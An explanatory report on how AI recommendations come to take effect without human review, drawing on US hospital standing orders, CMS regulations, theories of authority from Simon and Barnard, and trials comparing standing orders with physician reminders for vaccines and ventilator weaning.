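# How AI advice comes to be carried out without review: what clinical standing orders and delegation rules show

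## Advice, orders and authority in a hospital

Organizations usually introduce an AI system as an adviser, and a person with the authority to decide accepts, changes or ignores its recommendations. Later, such recommendations may take effect without review, sometimes because managers chose that arrangement and sometimes because reviewers stopped checking them. Hospitals experienced this change long before AI. Much of a patient's daily care consists of staff carrying out decisions that a clinician made earlier, often for patients in general. Medicine therefore has rules, and some trial results, on when staff can act on one person's judgement without further review.

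### Who orders, who carries out, who checks

Getting a drug to a hospital patient usually involves three people. A prescriber, most often a physician, writes an order, an instruction that the hospital expects others to carry out. A pharmacist checks the order and supplies the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient.

Federal rules determine much of who may do what in US hospitals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), staff prepare and give drugs on the orders of the practitioner responsible for the patient's care. Other practitioners may also order drugs if hospital policy, medical staff bylaws and state law on scope of practice (the acts a profession may legally perform) all permit it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), nurses or other qualified personnel give the drugs or supervise those who do, and a practitioner who is authorized to write orders and responsible for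 the patient must sign the drug orders.

Pharmacists review medication orders and sometimes make part of the decision themselves. Federal inspectors ask hospitals whether the pharmacy routinely reviews orders before the first dose, and whether pharmacists take their questions to the prescriber and note the discussion in the patient's record. A physician may also write "pharmacy to dose" for an antibiotic, and the pharmacist then works out the amount based on the patient's details and other drugs.

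A signature on an order shows who took responsibility for it, but not that anyone examined the case before the patient got the drug. A separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires the ordering practitioner, or another one responsible for the patient, to date, time and authenticate (sign) every order promptly, including spoken orders. The signature often comes after a nurse has already acted. CMS, the agency that runs the federal Medicare insurance program, accepted this in a letter on orders written in advance. The letter said that a practitioner must authenticate the use of such orders, but that the timing of the paperwork should not delay emergency care.

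Advice, unlike an order, has no effect until someone entitled to decide adopts it. Suppose a kidney specialist, there only to give an opinion, writes in the chart that the team might consider halving a dose. The nurse who reads the note is right to give the full dose that evening. If the responsible physician then orders the half dose, the nurse must give it or raise an objection. The medical content is the same in both notes, but if nobody acts on the specialist's advice, the treatment stays as it was. Ignoring the physician's order is a lapse that somebody will have to explain.

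Review means that someone examines a particular case with the information to find fault with it and the power to stop or change it. A pharmacist who checks an order against the patient's other drugs is reviewing it, but a clerk who only confirms that the form is signed is not.

### When advice has become authority

The most useful definition of authority for this purpose comes from the study of public administration. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Herbert Simon (1997) writes that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets a superior's decision guide his behavior "without independently examining the merits of that decision". The superior needs only acquiescence and does not try to convince anyone. Advice, by contrast, has to reach the right person in a persuasive form, and Simon observed that most of what a head office sends out never changes what anyone does.

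Under this definition, authority depends on the conduct of the person who follows, not on rank. In Simon's example, an executive who asks a secretary to handle a decision about file cabinets, and accepts the secretary's recommendation without reexamining it, has accepted the secretary's authority. Authority can therefore run upward and sideways as well as down. In a hospital, a physician who writes "pharmacy to dose" and never looks at the resulting dose has accepted the pharmacist's authority on dosing. Simon had people in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a physician who accepts a computer's recommendation unexamined, whether or not anyone has given the computer a rank.

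*The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946) describes a subordinate who follows a decision irrespective of his own judgement of its merits. That covers a nurse who thinks a dose is too high and gives it anyway. Simon's later wording draws attention to a nurse who never formed a view. The doubtful nurse might voice the objection if questioned, or on a worse day, but a nurse with no view has nothing to report. Having no view is the more common concern when software's advice is nearly always right.

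Simon took much of this from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote in 1938 that every member of an organization has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders that the person accepts without consciously questioning them. Barnard thought the zone widened as the rewards of belonging increasingly outweighed the burdens. Simon renamed it the "zone of acceptance" and added that habit and a sense of common purpose widen it at least as much as the threat of punishment does. Habit matters most for software. When a program's last three hundred suggestions were fine, people become readier to accept the next one without question, and this can happen without a manager's approval.

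Barnard also wrote that a person accepts a communication as authoritative only if they understand it, believe it is consistent with the organization's purpose, believe it is compatible with their own interest, and are able to comply with it. None of these conditions requires the communication to be correct. A routine suggestion on a physician's screen will meet all four almost every time, whether or not it suits the patient.

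Barnard seems to have become uneasy with this picture. *Barnard's Regret* recounts that nearly two decades after the book, he came to believe that moral responsibility might guide people in organizations more powerfully than executive authority. The article proposes replacing self-interested indifference with ethical acceptance, in which people comply because they judge it right to do so. Hospitals rely on something like this when they expect a nurse or pharmacist to challenge a bad order from someone senior.

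Advice becomes authority when it takes effect in a particular case and nobody entitled to refuse it has examined its merits in that case. The rate at which people agree with the adviser doesn't show whether this has happened. Suppose two physicians each agree with a computer 99 times in 100, but one reads every chart and the other opens none. The first is taking advice, while the second has accepted the computer as an authority.

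Physicians can examine advice to different degrees, so the line between advice and authority is less clear in practice than on paper. A physician may check the dose but take the choice of drug on trust, which gives the computer authority over only the choice of drug. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) include such partial review in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, where they define "AI delegation" as adopting an AI recommendation into a consequential decision with limited verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. They acknowledge that the evidence for this behavior is thin, since most studies record what people intend or report about their use of AI, and few observe what they rely on in consequential decisions. From here on, this report uses "delegation" in its medical sense of giving a person or system a task while keeping responsibility for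 it.

### One renewal, three routes

An invented case shows how the change can happen. A woman of 64 takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and her supply is running out. Her clinic's software displays a suggestion to her physician to renew it at the same dose for 90 days, with a note that her last blood pressure reading was good. Two weeks ago, a heart specialist started her on spironolactone. Both drugs can raise potassium in the blood, and together they can raise it enough to disturb the heartbeat. The spironolactone is in her chart, but the software's suggestion doesn't take it into account.

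This is a small problem as long as the suggestion is only advice. The computer saves someone from having to remember a date, but the physician still opens the chart, sees the spironolactone and orders a blood test before deciding on the renewal.

Now the clinic's physicians decide that renewals take up too much of their day, so they write a standing order, which lets named staff act on any patient who meets criteria set in advance. A nurse may accept the software's suggestion if the patient's blood pressure was below 140/90 within the past six months and potassium was normal within the past year. The woman qualifies because her last potassium test, which was normal, predates the new drug. The nurse renews her lisinopril without a physician examining her case. The mistake is a missing criterion, which anyone can find by reading the order. Adding a line about new drugs would protect later patients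 from the same mistake. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires hospitals that use standing orders to have medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders review them regularly.

In a clinic with no standing order, the same thing can happen even though policy requires a physician to approve each renewal. In the first month, the physician reads the charts, finds the suggestions sound, and begins to read faster. By the sixth month, the physician approves a queue of forty in a few minutes at the end of the day, including the woman's. This is nominal review, in which the record shows a review but nobody examined the case. The physician keeps formal authority, the right to decide, but no longer has real authority, the effective control over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which introduced this distinction, describes a poorly informed boss who rubber-stamps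 a subordinate's proposal.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, extends the point to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the sign-off. The argument is theoretical, and the paper's experiments instead test how far companies can shift the recommendations of commercial models, but it fits the clinic well. The physician sees "renew" as the proposal and a good blood pressure reading as the reason for it, with no mention of potassium. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno would ask whether the physician has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the suggestion, and forty renewals at the end of a clinic day leave little time.

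The remaining route is a default. The software sends the renewal to the pharmacy after 48 hours unless the physician cancels it. The physician is on leave that week, so the renewal goes out, this time without any signature. Under a default, a physician who neglects the queue lets renewals go out, whereas the same neglect would leave patients without their drug if approval were required. For most people on blood pressure treatment, an unreviewed renewal is probably better than a lapse in treatment, which carries its own risks. A clinic could reasonably choose the default for that reason, although it is worse for this woman.

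A standing order is adopted deliberately and has a text, a date and authors. A habit of signing without review usually has none of these, because it develops over many evenings when a tired person does a little less. A default can arise either way. If a committee debates the 48-hour rule and writes down which drugs it covers, it has in effect adopted a standing order. If the setting came with the software and nobody changed it, the vendor's staff decided what the clinic does when nobody responds. Park complains more broadly that organizations buying commercial AI inherit value judgements they can neither see clearly nor renegotiate.

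On any of these routes the pharmacist may still catch the combination. But the order looks like any other, and the pharmacist may well assume that a prescriber thought about the potassium.

### When the adviser can also act

So far the computer has only displayed a line of text, and a person, or a timer that a person set, has turned it into a prescription. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software as well as producing text for people to use. Where the law allows it, an agent with access to the clinic's ordering system could read the woman's chart, conclude that a renewal is due, send the prescription to the pharmacy and message her that it is ready.

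Simon's definition needs extending to cover an agent that sends the prescription itself. It describes a person who lets another's decision guide what he does, and the definition in Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno likewise assumes a person who adopts the recommendation. When the agent places the order, no one at the clinic does either. The closest thing to acceptance came earlier, when someone gave the agent permission to place orders. The clinic has to set any limits on its zone of acceptance in those permissions, since no physician or nurse will be there to refuse an individual order.

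Whether the patient is worse off is a separate question. An agent that reads the whole chart might notice the spironolactone that the physician with forty renewals missed. But a nurse working under the standing order may hear the woman mention her new pills, while an agent learns of them only if they are in the record or it asks. An agent can also repeat a mistake with every similar patient before anyone looks at one of the cases.

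Removing review can be the right thing to do. Simon thought one of the main uses of authority was to let people with the relevant expertise make each decision. In his example, a firefighter does not choose between a hose and an extinguisher because an officer has already chosen. Simon also pointed out that training staff well can make some reviews unnecessary. In US hospitals, the Code of Federal Regulations allows staff to give influenza and pneumococcal vaccines without a practitioner's signed order for each patient, provided they follow a physician-approved policy and check for contraindications first.

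General principles are not enough to decide which reviews a hospital should drop. Simon compared two proposals for reorganizing a small health department. One added a layer of supervisors, because too many people reported to the health officer and some lacked training. The other removed that layer, because approvals came late and too many matters went through "review and re-review". An accepted principle of good administration supported each proposal, so someone had to examine the department itself to choose between them.

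For the clinic, too, we should ask whether anyone decided that physicians would stop examining renewals. If they stopped because of a standing order, a document names the people who decided. If they stopped because of a default setting, a settings log or vendor's manual may record the decision. If they kept signing renewals but stopped reading them, there may be no answer, because nobody at the clinic could say in which month the reading stopped.

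## Standing orders: how a physician's judgement becomes a rule others carry out

With a standing order, a physician writes down a judgement in advance instead of making it at the bedside. The nurse who uses the order only has to decide whether the patient meets the criteria, so any part of the physician's judgement that was not written down is missing when the nurse acts.

### A potassium order, field by field

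Potassium replacement is a good example because the dose depends on a lab result, and too little or too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat. The *Outpatient Electrolyte Replacement Protocol* (2026) from Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, is for outpatients who have come in for an infusion.

To be eligible under the potassium entry, a patient must have a potassium level below 3.5 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/L), a creatinine level below 1.5, and recent lab results from before the infusion. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Kidneys that clear it poorly often clear potassium poorly too, so an ordinary dose can raise the patient's potassium too far. The order therefore does not permit the nurse to give potassium to a patient whose creatinine is 1.5 or higher, however low their potassium is.

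The entry then sets out the permitted action. A patient at 3.3 or 3.4 gets 20 mEq of potassium chloride, and a patient between 3.0 and 3.2 gets 40. Below 3.0 the dose is still 40, but the nurse must also contact a physician or nurse practitioner. Passing a case up when it falls outside set limits is usually called escalation. Here it doesn't delay treatment, because the entry doesn't tell the nurse to wait for an answer before giving the dose. The nurse may give the potassium by vein or by mouth, and the entry covers a single treatment.

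To carry this out, the nurse enters an order in the computer and signs it "Per protocol: cosign required". The patient's record then contains an order that still needs a practitioner's signature and that perhaps no practitioner has seen yet.

The criteria have gaps. The potassium entry doesn't define "recent" in days, so the nurse has to judge whether last week's blood test is recent enough. It also doesn't mention other drugs, the same omission that let the woman in the renewal example go unnoticed.

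Other parts of a standing order establish who is responsible for it and who may use it. The heading of Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Nurse-Managed Electrolyte Protocol* (2024) gives its approval date (August 2024), its effective date (a month later) and the date of the version it replaced (February 2022). The protocol lists the intensive care units and other wards where it applies, and assigns the work to registered nurses. Nurses may use it only after a provider has ordered it for the specific patient. Someone responsible for the patient has therefore decided that the protocol is suitable, even if nobody reviews each dose.

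The hospital training course *Order Sets, Protocols, Preprinted & Standing Orders* (Calloway, 2016) uses "protocol" only for documents that need this first order. It uses "standing order" for one that a nurse can start alone, such as giving a tetanus shot to an emergency department patient who is due for one. But Calloway adds that some hospitals use the two terms interchangeably, so a document's title is not a reliable sign of who can start it.

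The same hospital system can also have different rules for the same lab result. Houston Methodist's *ICU IMU Electrolyte Replacement Normal Magnesium* (2026), an order set, or prepared menu of orders, lists much larger doses for patients in intensive and intermediate care.

| Potassium result (mEq/L) | Houston Methodist, outpatients | Houston Methodist, intensive and intermediate care |
|---|---|---|
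| 3.6 | None | 20 mEq, by mouth or vein |
| 3.4 | 20 mEq, by mouth or vein | 60 mEq, by mouth or vein |
| 3.1 | 40 mEq, by mouth or vein | 80 mEq, by vein only |
| 2.8 | 40 mEq, by mouth or vein, and contact a physician or nurse practitioner | 80 mEq, by vein only |

The difference presumably reflects how closely staff watch the patients. In intensive care, nurses recheck potassium two hours after the largest dose, and the physician can tick a box to have them call if urine output drops. An outpatient may already be home two hours after a dose. A nurse who used the intensive care doses in the infusion clinic would give three times the intended amount at a potassium reading of 3.4, so the setting is an essential part of the order.

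### The dispute of 2008

American emergency departments let nurses start treatment under approved protocols for decades before federal guidance clearly allowed it. A child with a fever could get acetaminophen at triage, where a nurse sorts arriving patients by urgency, without waiting for a physician. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, officially required an order for the individual patient first. Pat Adamski, the head of the commission's standards interpretation group, said in *CMS memo OKs use of standing orders* (2008), a trade newsletter article, that the commission had known this requirement was a problem, particularly in emergency departments and in obstetric units with newborns.

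Texas Children's Hospital then asked the commission for a clarification. Adamski's group answered that nurses who gave drugs under a protocol were breaking its standard, because medication orders should be specific to the patient. On February 8, 2008, CMS took a similar position in guidance to state inspectors. Even if a hospital's medical staff had approved a protocol, a practitioner responsible for the patient still had to give an order to start it.

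The heads of two emergency physicians' organizations and the Emergency Nurses Association protested together to the Joint Commission. In *CMS guidance, SIG response cast doubt about propriety of some standing orders* (2008), Jedd Roe, who ran an emergency department in Michigan, complained that the CMS guidance went against 30 years of practice. Denise King, president of the nurses' association, thought state nursing boards should decide what nurses may do, but advised against ignoring CMS, which could withhold a hospital's Medicare payments.

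According to Joe Luria, medical director of the emergency department at the children's hospital in Cincinnati, his nurses had been offering acetaminophen or ibuprofen at triage to children with pain or fever who met set criteria. After the Joint Commission group's answer, hospital executives told the department to stop. Luria said compliance with the program, which covered screening children and documenting whether they got the medicine, fell from over 80 percent to zero. Nurses still asked about pain but no longer treated it at triage.

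This is one department's account of its own figures, and it doesn't include how long the children then waited for relief. According to Luria, getting a physician's approval for each child would have meant stopping triage, so staff gave up on the treatment. The executives had presumably wanted a physician to consider each dose, but nobody gave any doses at triage.

In October, CMS withdrew the note. CMS's *"Standing Orders" in Hospitals* (2008), the letter that said paperwork should not delay emergency care, explained that the note might cause confusion about whether staff could respond quickly under a standing order. CMS now expected staff to enter the order in the patient's record as soon as possible after acting on it, much as they would a spoken order, and the physician to sign afterwards. Barbara Tomar of the American College of Emergency Physicians told the newsletter that the dispute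 had always been about when physicians must document these orders, not whether they must. The newsletter's subheading wrongly stated that the physician's signature was "no longer required", when CMS had changed only the timing of the signature.

### From a letter to a regulation

CMS proposed a regulation on standing orders in 2011 and finalized it the next year, as part of a larger effort to cut hospitals' administrative costs. CMS (2012) estimated that the standing order provision alone would save hospitals $90 million a year. Most of the comments it summarized on this provision were favorable. Supporters predicted faster care, more consistent treatment and more time for physicians with patients.

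One commenter strongly disagreed, writing that hospital staff would be acting in good faith on a printed page with no physician's order behind it, which could put them and the hospital in legal difficulty. CMS replied that liability was beyond the scope of the rule and that no hospital had to use standing orders. It also wrote that, "first and foremost", an authorized practitioner must give an initiating order before staff use a standing order for a particular patient. That sounds much like the note CMS had withdrawn in 2008. But in the same reply CMS also described standing orders that authorized staff initiate, so it is hard to tell whether it meant to require a practitioner's order first.

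The agency's instructions to inspectors were clearer. Under entry A-0457, on standing orders, CMS's *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals* (2013), part of the Medicare State Operations Manual, allows a hospital to let a nurse start treatment without a prior specific order from the treating physician, provided the hospital meets the regulation's conditions. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) revised many other entries in March 2026 but did not change this one.

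### Four conditions, and what each one prevents

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows staff to give drugs under a standing order only if the order meets the conditions in section 482.24(c)(3).

The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders must all review and approve the order. In the proposed version, the medical staff would have decided "in consultation with" the other two. Some commenters wanted nurses and pharmacists to be full partners, one noting that these orders often cover several disciplines, and CMS agreed. The potassium order suggests why this matters. A physician may know the right dose for a given result, but a pharmacist is more likely to ask what else the patient takes, and a nurse will know whether anyone in the infusion clinic can find a creatinine result before the patient has to leave. If physicians write the order alone, it can easily be medically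 sound but impossible for staff to follow, and they will then find ways around it.

Under CMS guidance, the hospital must also show that the order is consistent with nationally recognized, evidence-based guidelines, though it doesn't have to copy a national template. This requirement protects patients from one physician's habits. Calloway explains that preprinted orders in some hospitals traditionally belonged to individual physicians, such as a surgeon with a personal set for knee replacements. An odd preference in those orders affects only that surgeon's patients until the hospital tells every nurse to follow them.

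That proof concerns the treatment, and a guideline on potassium doses may not address whether a nurse can safely start treatment without a physician. CMS acknowledged that much of the evidence on standing orders in hospitals came from rapid response teams, the staff who respond when a patient's condition is getting worse. The next section describes trials in other settings, which are more informative.

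The same medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders must review each order regularly, and once a year is enough. Otherwise nurses could keep using an order for years after the evidence for it had changed, without anyone deciding to renew it. Reviewers should ask whether the order still matches current guidelines, whether its use has led to preventable harm, and whether staff have been following it. If staff haven't, the reviewers should consider whether they need training or the order needs rewriting. The hospital must also have a way to update orders when guidelines change. Its quality department may write the review, but CMS says the leaders must read the report and act on it where necessary.

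The review can miss harm caused by the order. CMS doesn't expect reviewers to look at bad outcomes that were a likely result of the patient's illness, unless they suspect that the order made things worse. This is sensible, since very sick patients often do badly whatever the nurse does. But a heart rhythm problem in a patient with heart disease looks like a result of the disease, so a reviewer with no reason to suspect the potassium may never check the dose.

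Finally, a responsible practitioner must promptly date, time and sign the order in the patient's record. The signature can't undo a dose already given, but it makes someone answerable for the treatment and gives that person a chance to stop the next dose. Under the CMS guidance, practitioners must be able to change, cancel or decline to sign an order that the patient didn't need, and the record must show that they did so. The annual reviewers could use those entries to find where the criteria are too loose. A practitioner who signs in place of the one who gave the order takes responsibility for its being complete and accurate, and should know how the patient has been doing.

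In the 2008 letter, CMS ruled out systems in which physicians sign entries they can't yet view, and said that failing to object to an entry within a set period is not authentication. The clinic in the renewal example sent prescriptions to the pharmacy after 48 hours unless the physician cancelled them. Under the letter, a hospital couldn't treat that physician's silence as a signature on the record. But the ruling is about signatures and doesn't by itself prevent a hospital from letting staff act before the physician responds.

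Federal rules require practitioners to sign spoken orders "promptly". Until 2012, they had to sign within 48 hours if state law set no deadline. CMS dropped this limit and left the timing to states and hospitals. A hospital association objected that a deadline made prescribers accountable for their orders and confirmed that staff had understood and carried them out correctly. Another commenter asked who would now catch the errors. CMS answered that most commenters found the deadline burdensome and saw no matching gain in safety. It cited these opinions but gave no count of errors missed because of late signatures. It refused a request to delete the word "promptly" from the rule.

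A nurse starts a standing order after the committee has approved it and before it is signed. According to CMS, each use must be medically appropriate for the patient. Yet a hospital may not use standing orders in a way that requires staff who can't write orders to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice, a limit discussed in a later section. A hospital can meet both requirements only if the criteria leave the nurse little to judge. The nurse can apply "creatinine below 1.5" by reading a number, whereas "if the patient seems able to tolerate it" would require something closer to a diagnosis. Federal rules also prohibit hospitals from using standing orders to restrain or seclude patients.

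### When a menu is only a menu

Hospitals use "order set" for two different things, which the CMS guidance distinguishes by who can start the treatment. Suppose a physician opens a list of pneumonia treatments, ticks an antibiotic and signs. If nobody could have given the antibiotic before the signature, the list is only a menu. The physician was free to ignore it, alter it or write an order from scratch. CMS treats the result as an ordinary order for one patient, so the conditions for standing orders don't apply.

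The conditions on standing orders apply whenever hospital policy lets a nurse begin before a physician has ordered anything for a patient, whatever the hospital calls the document. Some order sets are part menu and part standing order. In the CMS guidance's example, an order set includes a protocol under which nurses start potassium replacement themselves. The hospital must put that protocol through the full approval process before adding it to the menu, even though a physician will later select it for a particular patient.

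The order set at Houston Methodist offers potassium doses for different ranges of results. Whether it works as a rule depends on how staff use it. A physician who looks at today's result and picks the matching line has chosen the dose. But if the physician selected the whole table on Monday and a nurse picks a line from it when a new result arrives on Wednesday, the nurse is applying a rule, even though the table on the screen could be the same.

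Regulating menus more lightly makes sense because a physician is supposed to think about each patient while choosing, but this assumption can fail. The 2008 letter described some order sets as a standard combination of drugs and actions that staff follow without amendment whenever the physician selects it. At that time, CMS let a practitioner sign the last page of a printed set and initial any page with selections or changes. Ticked boxes didn't need their own initials unless the option itself had been altered. A physician could therefore comply by accepting the standard combination out of habit, without considering every line.

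A pure menu can therefore get less scrutiny than a standing order. Three groups of hospital leaders have to examine a standing order because no physician will see the patient's case first. The federal conditions don't require them to examine a menu, because a physician will see the case first. If that physician signs without looking, neither check has taken place. The 2008 letter advised hospitals to have their medical staff approve preprinted order sets, which would help with the menu's content but not with careless choices from it.

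### Britain's Patient Group Directions

Britain has a narrower and more formal version of the standing order. A Patient Group Direction is a written instruction that lets members of listed health professions supply or give a medicine to patients who meet its criteria, without a prescription for each one. Vaccination clinics rely heavily on these directions. A pharmacist and a doctor or dentist sign the direction, and the organization responsible for the service authorizes it. Each professional needs individual written authorization to use it and can't hand the task to a colleague.

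The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 specify what a British Patient Group Direction must contain, including how long it lasts, which patients it excludes, the maximum dose and when to seek a doctor's advice. The US regulation sets out how a hospital must approve and review a standing order, but leaves most of its contents to guidance and hospital policy. British doctors do not have to countersign each treatment given under a Patient Group Direction, whereas US hospitals need a practitioner's signature for every treatment given under a standing order except influenza and pneumococcal vaccines. Britain therefore relies more on the document and on the professional who applies it.

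### Treatment first, signature later

After CMS accepted that nurses could start treatment before a physician signed the order, hospitals still had to work out how far the permission went. The CMS guidance describes standing orders as suited to emergencies and to evidence-based treatment where it isn't practical for a nurse to get an order first. But its examples also include recovery areas after surgery and routine immunizations for newborns, which a hospital can plan for well in advance.

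Hospitals have gone further than the guidance, which refers to cases where getting an order is impractical. Calloway gives the example of a surgery center whose standing order has nurses start an intravenous drip on every patient before an operation. These patients have appointments, so a physician could probably order the drip the day before. The center might reasonably argue that asking for the same order for every patient wastes everyone's time, but that only makes individual orders inconvenient.

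The American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) describes the supposed prohibition as a myth. Hospitals may use standing orders for strep tests, urine tests and electrocardiograms if the orders meet the usual conditions, and the association recommends similar safeguards for physicians' offices.

But Medicare may decline to pay for what its safety rules allow. The American Medical Association warns that insurers can refuse a claim if no physician has evaluated the patient, or if the record doesn't show why that patient needed the service. So a nurse can properly run a test under a standing order, and the hospital may still not be paid for it if no one recorded why that patient needed it.

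Inspectors do find violations, but the available counts are hard to interpret. Calloway reported federal data as of November 10, 2015, that listed 40 deficiencies under the heading for standing orders, 33 under drug orders, 179 under dating and signing records, and 312 under giving drugs. The last three headings cover many problems that have nothing to do with standing orders. We also can't say whether 40 is a lot without knowing how many hospitals the inspectors visited.

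The CMS instructions for inspectors are more informative. Inspectors ask for an example of a standing order, the guidelines that support it and proof that staff were trained on it. They then ask nurses to describe a typical case for using a standing order, and compare the answer with the written protocol. This is a good test because it can reveal a gap between the protocol and what nurses do. Inspectors also pull a sample of records in which a nurse started treatment, and check that someone documented the order and that a responsible practitioner signed it.

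Inspectors can't tell from the signature alone whether the practitioner looked at the case. The refusals that practitioners must record would give some indication, because if a department's physicians haven't declined to sign in several years, either the criteria are excellent or the physicians aren't reading the orders. But the listed steps don't include counting refusals. For spoken orders, CMS does tell inspectors to look for patterns, such as one ward or practitioner using them far more than others, and to investigate further when they find one.

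## What trials found when the physician's review was removed

A hospital can find out what a physician's review adds by sending the same recommendation to a physician for some patients and straight to a nurse for others. Researchers have made this comparison most directly with vaccines.

### The same computer, with and without the physician

Dexter, Perkins and colleagues (2004), in *Inpatient computer-based standing orders vs physician reminders*, studied 3,777 general medicine patients at a public teaching hospital in Indianapolis over 14 months in 1998 and 1999. The hospital's ordering system identified patients due for an influenza vaccine or a pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia.

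The next step depended on which team of physicians was treating the patient. The researchers had randomly assigned four teams to reminders and four to standing orders. Physicians on the reminder teams saw a prompt that included the vaccine order while they were entering other orders, but they had to place the order themselves. For the standing-order teams, the system sent the vaccine order to a nurse when the patient was about to go home. That order needed no physician's signature, according to AHRQ, the federal health research agency that helped pay for the trial.

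Under standing orders, 42 percent of eligible patients (163 of 385) got the influenza vaccine, against 30 percent (137 of 463) under reminders. For the pneumococcal vaccine, the figures were 51 percent (209 of 406) and 31 percent (132 of 423). These counts come from the Community Guide's *Vaccination Programs*, a set of evidence tables on ways to raise vaccination rates.

Many vaccine studies compare a standing order with no program at all, so their results combine the effect of identifying patients who are due with the effect of not having to wait for a physician. Identifying patients can make a large difference by itself. In an earlier trial, published in 2001, Dexter, Perkins and colleagues found that physicians who got reminders ordered the pneumococcal vaccine for 35.8 percent of eligible patients, compared with 0.8 percent for physicians who didn't. In the 2004 trial, the computer identified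 eligible patients in both groups using the same logic, so the main difference was whether a physician had to act before the nurse could.

The standing order reached the nurse at discharge, while the reminder came up during routine ordering, so timing may explain part of the gap. The Community Guide puts the influenza difference at 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.5 to 18.5. That interval is probably a little too narrow. It matches a calculation that treats every patient as a separate observation, but the researchers randomized only eight teams, and patients on one team share the same physicians.

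Clement McDonald, the trial's senior author, offered several guesses about why physicians passed over the reminders in *Standing Orders Put Flu Shots on Radar* (Baker, 2004). He said that some physicians probably wanted to get the patient discharged, that some patients had already declined the vaccine, and that some reminders got lost among other distractions or gave physicians "an easy opportunity to say no". Of these reasons, only the patient's refusal is something a careful review would have found.

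Baker reports that nurses working under the standing orders always checked whether the patient wanted the vaccine, had already had it or might be allergic to it. A nurse who asks these questions can find a fault in the order and stop it, so their check is a review in the sense used here. The trial therefore removed the physician's review but kept a short one at the bedside. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital physicians, reported that nurses gave a reason for 98 percent of the eligible patients who went without a vaccine, and that the most common reason was the patient's refusal.

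The same summary mentions no adverse reactions, but the trial was too small to rule out uncommon ones. Nurses gave 372 vaccinations under standing orders, and even if none caused a reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 120. The trial also didn't measure whether fewer patients later fell ill or died, so the case for the extra vaccinations depends on other evidence that the vaccines work.

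### One Bronx hospital, three denominators

*Improving the rates of inpatient pneumococcal vaccination* (Coyle and Currie, 2004), published in the same month, describes a smaller trial. It ran for four months in 1999 on three 30-bed wards of a Bronx hospital affiliated with the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. On one ward, a pharmacist activated a standing order to vaccinate every eligible patient who consented. On another, the pharmacist activated computer reminders to physicians. The third ward continued its usual practice. Eligible patients were 65 or older, had not had the vaccine and were competent to consent.

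Coyle and Currie reported each result as a share of three different groups, and the choice of group changes the figure a great deal.

| Share who got the vaccine, out of | Standing order ward | Reminder ward |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients who agreed to have it | 98% of 42 | 23% of 35 |
| All eligible patients | 73% of 56 | 15% of 55 |
| All patients admitted | 28% of 147 | 7% of 122 |

The percentages in each column are based on the same few vaccinated patients, 41 on the standing order ward and 8 on the reminder ward. On the third ward, 1 of the 155 patients admitted got the vaccine.

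The figures for patients who agreed to vaccination are the best evidence about the physician's step. On the reminder ward, 27 of the 35 eligible patients who agreed were not vaccinated, even though the computer had prompted their physicians. The figures for all eligible patients also include those who refused, and these are the figures to compare with the 51 and 31 percent in Indianapolis. The figures for all admissions are useful for planning a vaccine program, but they are low mainly because most patients on the ward weren't eligible.

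This trial is weaker evidence than the one in Indianapolis because it tested each method on only one ward and did not assign patients or physicians to the wards at random. More diligent nurses on the standing order ward would produce similar results, although a gap of 98 to 23 percent is hard to explain by diligence alone.

Removing the physician's review doesn't guarantee that anyone else will act. In a Pennsylvania program included in the Community Guide, nurses assessed patients and reminded physicians about influenza vaccine, and 3 percent of eligible patients got it. The share rose to 21 percent the next year, when the nurses had a standing order, and to 43 percent a year later, after the program added an education campaign. At three primary care clinics in North Carolina, pneumococcal vaccination barely changed after standing orders began, going from 16.9 to 15.7 percent.

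### Taking patients off a ventilator

Taking a patient off a mechanical ventilator too early is more dangerous than giving an unnecessary vaccination, which usually does little harm. The patient may struggle to breathe, and staff may have to put the tube back. Waiting too long also has risks, such as lung infections and blood clots. Physicians seem to lean toward waiting. Blackwood, Alderdice and colleagues (2011), in *Use of weaning protocols for reducing duration of mechanical ventilation*, noted that doctors tend to underestimate a patient's chance of managing without the machine.

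A weaning protocol replaces some of that judgement with a daily routine. *A Prospective, Controlled Trial of a Protocol-based Strategy to Discontinue Mechanical Ventilation* (Krishnan, Moore and colleagues, 2004) tested a version in which nurses and respiratory therapists first went through a checklist. Problems such as low blood oxygen, a very fast heart rate or the lack of a cough reflex ruled a patient out for the day. For the rest, staff divided breaths per minute by the average breath size in liters, since failing patients tend to take quick, shallow breaths. Patients who scored 105 or less then tried breathing for an hour without the ventilator's full support, and staff told the physicians the results.

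Blackwood, Burns and colleagues (2014) reviewed 17 trials with 2,434 patients in *Protocolized versus non-protocolized weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, written for Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence. In the 14 trials with usable data on total ventilator time, weaning protocols cut that time by an average of 26 percent, from roughly 96 hours to 71. They found no detectable difference in deaths or in the share of patients who needed the breathing tube put back in. Results varied widely between trials. The reduction was 47 percent in surgical units and essentially zero in neurosurgical units.

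The trials compared having a protocol with not having one, and in some of them physicians kept the decision, so the results don't prove that physicians should step aside. One of the best known trials is reported in *Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Ely, Baker and colleagues, 1996). Staff screened 300 patients every day. In one group, patients who passed the screen also had a two-hour breathing test, and staff notified the physician when a patient passed it. Attending physicians made every clinical decision in both groups. Rubenfeld, in *Weaning physicians from weaning*, remarked that the researchers had cut ventilator time by 25 percent "with a telephone call". In this report's terms, the notification was advice, and it worked because it gave the physician a fresh test result on the day the patient was ready.

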